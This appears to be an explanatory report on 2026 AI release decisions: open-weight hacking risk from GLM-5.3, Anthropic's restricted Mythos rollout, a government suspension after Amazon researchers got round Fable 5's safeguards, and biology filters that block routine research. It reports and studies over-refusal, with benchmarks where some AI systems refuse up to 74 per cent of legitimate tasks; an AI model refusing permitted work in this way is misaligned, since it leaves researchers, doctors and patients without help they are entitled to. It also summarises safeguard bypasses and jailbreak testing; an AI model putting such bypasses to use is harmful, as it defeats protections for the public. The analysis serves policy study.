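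The weakness of comparing a model with its competitors is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If five companies in turn publish models, each 3 points better than the last, no single release adds much, but open models end up 15 points better. California later avoided this problem in SB 53 by leaving other companies' models out of the baseline. OpenAI's question about High capability also sets a limit that does not depend on what competitors have released.

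The tests could not show what attackers could do with better retraining methods a few years later, and OpenAI cannot update the copies people already have. This matters less if newer open models overtake gpt-oss, because attackers would then use those. OpenAI also judged its own product, although it published its method in enough detail for critics to challenge it. Still, checking an irreversible step was well worth a three-week delay, and the results supported the release.

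### Chinese open models in 2026

American open models soon fell behind. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it appeared in June 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, with a foreword by their Republican chairs. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model matches them on both price and performance. Airbnb, for example, runs a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

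The chairs compared this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They feared that companies would come to depend on models shaped by developers answerable to Beijing, and that the terms would then get worse. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But nobody can switch off a copy that a company runs itself, so the company is safer from that kind of pressure than a customer of a hosted service.

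They also feared hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security companies tested it. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the scores in the table, which come from Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can break into hardened software.

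| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 was therefore well behind the best closed models of that summer at breaking into systems, though it slightly outscored both on a test of finding weaknesses. Washington was alarmed instead by the comparison with an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open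 model for hacking so far.

Other tests give some reason not to overstate the threat. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In July, the American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off averaged 20. But GLM-5.3, which appeared the following month, scored much higher on the same benchmark. The simulated networks in AISI's tests have no human defenders, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a well-protected company.

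Attackers were already using weaker open models. Several of South Korea's largest banks were hacked in late September and early October, and the chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is a near harm, and DeepSeek cannot recall the model.

The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Barring Chinese models from this work would reduce American dependence on them, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. Building up American open models would replace the Chinese ones with models that criminals could also download. In August Meta seemed ready to lead the American challenge with a model called Muse Spark, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. A bill promoting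 American open models was advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Does holding back help if others release months later?

A company that withholds a model cannot keep the model's abilities out of circulation for long if competitors publish models with similar abilities within half a year. It can still lower the risk by giving defenders time. Suppose a new hacking ability creates a 0.1 per cent chance of a national disaster in each month that it is freely available, until defenders repair the weaknesses it exploits, which takes five months.

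- If the first developer publishes immediately, the total chance is about 0.5 per cent.
- If it shares the model only with defenders, and a competitor publishes five months later, the repairs are finished and the chance is close to zero.
- If it withholds the model and nobody makes repairs, the five dangerous months start when the competitor publishes, and the total is again about 0.5 per cent.

Withholding a model helps only to the extent that defenders use the time it gives them. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, although finding a weakness is easier than getting everyone to install the fix.

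Time helps much less against biological weapons. Software companies can repair a flaw in weeks, but developing a vaccine and stockpiling it usually takes far longer, and no one can know in advance which pathogen an attacker will choose. Five months of restraint by one company would do little unless other companies also held back. NTIA made a similar point about countries, writing that the success of restrictions depends largely on international agreement.

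Withholding a model from the public may also slow competitors. The House chairs say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. If so, withholding a model would keep it from most of these developers and could lengthen the gap. The size of this effect is unknown, and Z.ai's rapid progress through further training of its own model suggests that developers can also catch up without copying.

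The first company ready to publish a model with a given ability, wherever it is based, makes the most important decision. When Z.ai was preparing GLM-5.3, the next-best open model in its ExploitBench comparison scored 32.2 per cent. Z.ai could have kept the stronger ability out of general circulation until another open developer caught up, which Anthropic could no longer do. Z.ai used little of that power, delaying for two weeks.

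### Who pays for restraint

A developer that holds back a model loses sales and perhaps its lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said holding back Mythos had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, including competitors that did not hold back, so each company has a reason to wait for another to hold back first.

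Restricting access also harms users. A small charity or volunteer software project may not be among the selected partners and would then have to wait for tools that large companies already have. Customers who cannot afford the closed models may turn to the remaining open ones, including those from companies that test less. If only American developers hold back, they could therefore increase the use of Chinese models without preventing the release of those models.

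Open weights harm some people, often not the ones who benefit from them. A company can use an open model to make customer service cheaper, while a teenager's classmates use one to make fake sexual images of her. Withholding new models cannot remove the image generators already released, so she needs laws against making and sharing the images, and action against the apps and platforms that make abuse easy.

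### The case for openness and the case for restriction

The case for openness is strongest when a model's abilities are already available elsewhere or help defenders at least as much as attackers. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, expected GLM-5.3's low price to be "a boon for defensive security work". Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to strengthen its systems after OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026. Restricting such models would deprive defenders of a cheap tool, while criminals would keep the copies they had. Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims, which matters because much of the evidence on AI risk comes from developers.

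This reasoning is weaker when an ability is new. Defenders have to find and repair many weaknesses, any one of which could be enough for an attacker, and some hospitals and local governments take months to install updates. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run their own copies can leave these out. The House chairs estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. For biological weapons there may be no repair, and a mistaken release of the weights would be permanent.

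Restriction can be temporary. A developer could first give a model with a new dangerous ability to defenders and outside testers, then publish the weights once the main weaknesses have been repaired or the ability is available elsewhere. This would not affect most open models, because most are less capable than what people can already download. Users would wait a few months longer for a small number of models. For hacking, that delay seems reasonable even if only one company adopts it, provided that defenders use the time. For biology, the first release matters most, so a delay by one company or country does much less good unless others show similar restraint.

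## Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth that size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had published a copy they had built themselves.

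OpenAI reported that November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. This doesn't settle whether the caution was worthwhile, because the staged release may have reduced misuse, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be much use to scammers. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment, and the decision set a precedent for announcing that a finished model was dangerous, then releasing it in steps while outsiders studied it. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with a model unusually good at breaking into computers.

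### From the first models to the general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it only to selected defenders, under Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the defenders |
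| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives its reasons. Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an attacker in) better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would be less careful.

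Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many others depend on. The programme began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous output.

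On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for this. It released Fable 5 18 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the change as fast even when counted from April.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, newer than Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

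Anthropic delayed the release of most of the model's abilities by about three and a half months, counting from the first internal use, and kept its strongest hacking abilities restricted after that.

### An unprecedented danger only months away

Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would "soon" have models as capable as Mythos Preview, so the attacks it feared were months away, too close for discounting future harms to matter.

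Cybercrime is a near harm that Anthropic roughly estimates costs $500 billion a year. The danger from Mythos was far only in the sense that nobody had seen what would happen if almost anyone could cheaply exploit the flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids.

This made the delay easier to justify than many measures against far risks. If it cost Anthropic and its customers a total of $1 billion, it would break even by preventing 0.2 per cent of one year's cybercrime losses, even if no catastrophe was ever likely. If the only danger was a $1 trillion disaster, the delay would have to lower the probability of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points to break even. That is a small reduction, but not so small that any speculative argument would be enough to justify assuming it.

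### The export-control order

The government's order arrived on the Friday evening after the launch. The Commerce Department issued it under national security export controls, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. Americans could still legally use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

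The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order can also affect businesses that have built the model into their own software. A company might break the rules without noticing if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company argued that if every developer had to recall models over such a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop.

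Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon method's results. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, and users lost the model for very little safety benefit. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests covered only this bypass, so they could not rule out worse gaps in the safeguards.

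The order was also badly matched to the danger. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders, even though the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and it did not restrict American criminals. Other Anthropic models were unaffected, so the partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt warning of serious bypasses. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic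 broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had tried this kind of limited release voluntarily in 2019, but this time officials requested it. Some of the harm from the suspension may outlast it. A manager at the security firm Black Duck, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, said that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on models that could disappear from the market.

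### What the delay cost

The main evidence of the delay's commercial cost is Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead. The lost revenue is harder to judge, partly because Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve many more customers. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. Mythos Preview also cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for the June models. A general release in April would probably have reached fewer people at a higher price.

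The delay also made customers wait for abilities unrelated to hacking. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to finish a change to a 50-million-line program that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's staff had Mythos models throughout the delay, so the company got some of the benefit that it withheld from everyone else.

The delay also left some organisations less protected. About 50 partners had the model for the first eight weeks, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more a week before the general release. A hospital outside the programme benefited when a partner repaired software the hospital used, but it could not use Mythos Preview to search its own systems. It could still use weaker models. Business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7 in the first three weeks of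 a security tool that Anthropic released that spring.

The June release changed little for these outsiders, because Fable 5 blocked much of the work they needed. In October, six months after the first partners had publicly received their head start, Anthropic opened a larger programme that let qualifying security professionals apply for its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions.

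### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most partners did not publish how many flaws they had fixed, so outsiders cannot calculate the total benefit.

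The numbers are clearer for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The May numbers come from Anthropic's update and public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026). The later numbers come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
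| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Software projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company had also confirmed 827 serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet managed to report.

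In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but was suspicious of these figures. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep individual flaws secret, since publishing one before a patch exists helps attackers. The security industry usually waits 90 days before publishing. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking most of the evidence for the delay while it was under way.

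A harsher count came in November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6 per cent. That rate understates the repairs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the 217 comes from a separate public ledger with 7,349 entries. Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches on the same day. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, so maintainers had never received most of them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products.

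Other parts of VulnCheck's criticism are harder to answer. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its ledger since early September, but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The discoveries may have been unimportant, or defenders may have repaired the dangerous ones in time.

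Few open-source repairs were finished before the general release on 9 June, but defenders kept their head start because Fable 5 blocked hacking and so did not give attackers a comparable tool. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. By early September, the ledger already listed about 202 of its 217 fixes. The delay gave defenders time for hundreds of repairs to open-source software, a modest number compared with the flaws reported. The gain inside large companies may have been much greater.

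### Caution or marketing?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the warning was a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and traces it to GPT-2, whose announcement Amodei and other future Anthropic leaders helped write at OpenAI. He points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the April warning, and that two months later the company "tacked some guardrails on" and sold a Mythos-class model to anyone who could pay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that year, which gave it another reason to want attention.

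Anthropic can reply that it had announced in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The original restriction also had support outside the company. On the day it was announced, the independent developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

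Amodei made a broader defence on 21 October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had cost the company business while making AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises them:

- supporting California's SB 53;
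- putting very strict biology safeguards on its models;
- delaying Mythos;
- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- clashing with the US Department of War;
- supporting export controls;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China;
- publishing extensive reports on its models and their risks;
- contributing 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Calvin had his own list of nine items, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy. The policy dropped Anthropic's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei called the spending on computing ordinary business and defended the policy as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three other items better, including the draft bill.

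Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly and does not see them as schemes. But he suspects that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

The public record fits both caution and publicity-seeking, since either motive could lead a company to issue a warning and then release a product. Anthropic could also have been sincerely worried and glad of the attention. Independent results make it hard to believe that the danger was invented, though an accurate warning could still have been useful marketing. The British institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-stage attacks, and Mozilla had hundreds of real flaws to repair. OpenAI had no comparable evidence about GPT-2.

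Internal documents would be more informative. If safety determined the release date, they should contain a standard that Anthropic set in advance, test results from April and May that fell short of it, and results from June that met it. If the date instead followed deliveries of new chips, a competitor's plans or the share sale, the safety explanation would look much weaker. Sales forecasts from the spring would show whether managers believed they were giving up revenue. In its April announcement, Anthropic set no measurable standard for the safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards improved enough or the company lowered its requirements.

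The blocks on Fable 5 are some evidence of caution, because they annoyed paying customers after Anthropic had already benefited from the publicity. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged at the launch that some harmless queries would go to the older model. After 12 June, however, Anthropic also had to satisfy the Commerce Department, so its later strictness is weaker evidence of what it would have chosen alone.

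## Biology safeguards that block legitimate research

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked nearly all biology questions to lower the far risk of an epidemic from a biological weapon. These safeguards were broader than the model's hacking safeguards, which annoyed some programmers, and they immediately affected patients, students, doctors and researchers. In August, Anthropic let most everyday biology questions through but continued to block professional research.

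### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Very few people want a biological weapon, while a great many have questions about biology. Suppose that an AI company receives one million biology requests, ten of them malicious. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 malicious requests caught

0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000 harmless requests blocked

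The filter blocks about 50,000 harmless requests (false positives) and nine or ten malicious ones, so only about one blocked request in 5,300 is malicious. If engineers cut the error rate on harmless requests by 85 per cent, to 0.75 per cent, the filter still blocks about 7,500 harmless requests, and only one blocked request in 790 is malicious.

The filter can still be worthwhile despite this ratio. If each of the 50,000 false positives wastes $10 of time, the total cost is $500,000. Against a $1 trillion catastrophe, the filter breaks even if it lowers the probability by one in two million. The harm is greater when the filter delays medical research. If the 50,000 blocks together delayed by one day a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 27 people would die. To offset those deaths, the filter would have to lower the probability of an epidemic that killed ten million by about one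 in 365,000.

Wrong refusals also add up when an AI agent carries out research in many steps and a single refusal stops the work. If each of 20 steps has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong refusal, the agent finishes only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent if the chance is 0.75 per cent. These figures assume that wrong refusals occur at random, but in practice they cluster around certain subjects. A project on plant growth might never encounter one, while a project on influenza vaccines might fail almost every time.

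### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

In 2025, Anthropic wanted its filters to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company was mainly worried about novices who might recreate a known weapon, because tests showed that its models could not give a skilled researcher much dangerous help. By 2026 the company could no longer rule out such help. This made false positives much harder to avoid, because a skilled attacker's questions can resemble a legitimate virologist's.

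Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains the reasons for the June blocks. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. The company's tests indicated that it could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else", which is a claim about marginal risk. American intelligence agencies also thought that several states probably had active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

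Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can heal or harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic knew that a filter broad enough to cover such work would block many legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

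Anthropic had considered holding back the whole model until the filter was more precise, which it said would have taken weeks or months. Releasing the model with a broad filter spared programmers and lawyers that delay but wrongly blocked some people with biology questions. An older model still answered them, so they usually lost only the difference in quality between the two models. However, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

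Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, so the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Outside evidence of the danger is weaker, but it is also older. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant improvement overall, but it did find signs of progress on some steps. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. It also could not show what an expert might do with a model released a year later. Anthropic's tests addressed that question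 more directly, but the company was judging its own product.

### The August loosening

Anthropic trains its biology classifier on examples that follow written rules about what to allow. At launch, the classifier blocked harmful requests, dual-use requests and a wide safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The retrained classifier had a smaller safety margin but still blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

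In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to the older model) by about 85 per cent. If that figure is right, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks in those tests came from requests that the company was now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the next version of the model, describes the same figure more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the fall in all biology fallbacks could be smaller.

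The figure measures the number of requests, not their value, and one blocked request in molecular design may matter more to future patients than many homework questions. People who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam gained most, and doctors got more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

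Anthropic also published no figure for how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed, though it checked that the new one would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. In the invented example, the update would remove 42,500 false positives. If it also caught 9.4 malicious requests instead of 9.5, the company would be accepting one more missed attempt for every 425,000 harmless requests it unblocked. If it caught only 8.5, that would be one for every 42,500. Without that figure, outsiders can see that the update helped ordinary users, but they can't tell how it affected the far risk.

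### How OpenAI and Google set their limits

OpenAI made a similar choice, describing its approach to dual-use questions as conservative in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It concedes there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level that its tests of gpt-oss, an open model, were meant to rule out.

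Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it judged both models to be below its main danger threshold, the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert threshold.

All three companies therefore restricted biology without proof that their models had helped anyone build a weapon. Each defines its danger levels differently, so a "High" model at OpenAI and a model above Google's alert threshold may not be equally dangerous. The classifications don't show how often the safeguards block working biologists. Three groups of researchers tried to measure this in 2026.

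### What the benchmarks found

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that each concealed a biological hazard. The team tested AI agents in 16 setups, each pairing a model with the software it uses to access files and tools, and ran every task three times.

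The agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks, and between 1 and 62 per cent of those with hidden hazards. Nearly every setup refused routine tasks more often. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks in both categories. The models tested preceded Fable 5, so the results reflect the industry's general practice, not the June blocks.

Most refusals came from the companies' outer filters, before the model had examined the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4 per cent. Setups that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react mainly to alarming vocabulary. Making such filters stricter catches more hazardous tasks, but mostly because it blocks more tasks of every kind.

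When the team asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 per cent. But in one setup GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20 per cent of the routine tasks, on top of the 40 per cent that the filter had blocked. The small gain in detection may not have justified blocking more legitimate work.

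For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the danger of its subject, which is harmless, borderline or dual-use. In May 2026 they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across all three versions combined, so they do not show how often each model refused harmless requests.

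Whether a model refused depended more on the company behind it than on its country. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, although with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same stated reason, which again suggests a filter around the model rather than a judgement about each request.

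Weidener and colleagues also scored how well each model distinguished risky prompts from safe ones. Their measure, Youden's J, subtracts the refusal rate on safe prompts from the rate on risky ones, so a model that refuses 90 per cent of each scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more often than earlier versions but scored 65 per cent lower and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so users faced more refusals without any measured gain in safety.

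The two benchmarks have different standards for a good refusal. One of Weidener and colleagues' dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and a model improves its score by refusing. Wintermute and colleagues class a very similar request, for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as routine work towards an antivenom, so refusing it would look obstructive.

Marshall and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting the right answer depend on who is asking. Their benchmark has 542 prompts, which 15 experts wrote and sorted into three groups:

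- 249 prompts on the narrow set of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse for almost everyone;
- 149 prompts on dual-use research, which models should refuse for the general public but answer for verified scientists;
- 144 prompts on harmless biology, including general questions about dangerous subjects, which models should always answer.

A developer could use this division as a standard, but none has to. Wintermute and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of refusal rates that there is "currently no consensus" on how much research value is worth trading for safety. They don't think a benchmark can settle the question, because the answer depends on values and on other protections, such as DNA order screening. Without a shared limit, the strictest company hinders researchers the most, while a malicious user can try a more permissive competitor.

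### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It believed that no private company had disclosed such evidence before. All five cases involved models older or less capable than Fable 5, and Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | Possible benefit | What Anthropic's classifier did |
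|---|---|---|
| Enhancing the chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the original requests, though Claude later helped edit the research |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Recognising dangerous natural strains early | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones |
| Poxvirus genes that disable immune defences | Knowledge of how to weaken such viruses | Did not block a grant application that Opus 5 drafted in about an hour |
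| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly therapeutic, according to the researcher | Left the work largely unimpeded |

The cases partly support the filters. In the bird flu project, Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given. The researcher clearly wanted help, having exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

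They are much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm", and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company did not name the scientists partly because their aims were uncertain. All of them had got around its ban on users in certain regions, which is suspicious, but an honest scientist in a blocked country would have to do the same. A company that bans such users may never learn whether it stopped a weapons programme or a vaccine project.

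Scientists may not know what their own research is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Reading a researcher's requests more carefully cannot reveal a purpose the researcher doesn't know about.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. In a wider search over 30 days, the company found about 35 research efforts associated with institutions of hostile states. Even in this group, most of the work was ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

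The venom and toxin projects went ahead because Anthropic had built that classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to assess new molecules that might become either a medicine or a poison. The company concluded that no classifier could both protect the benefits of such research and prevent the harm. It now thinks it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

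### Verified access for scientists

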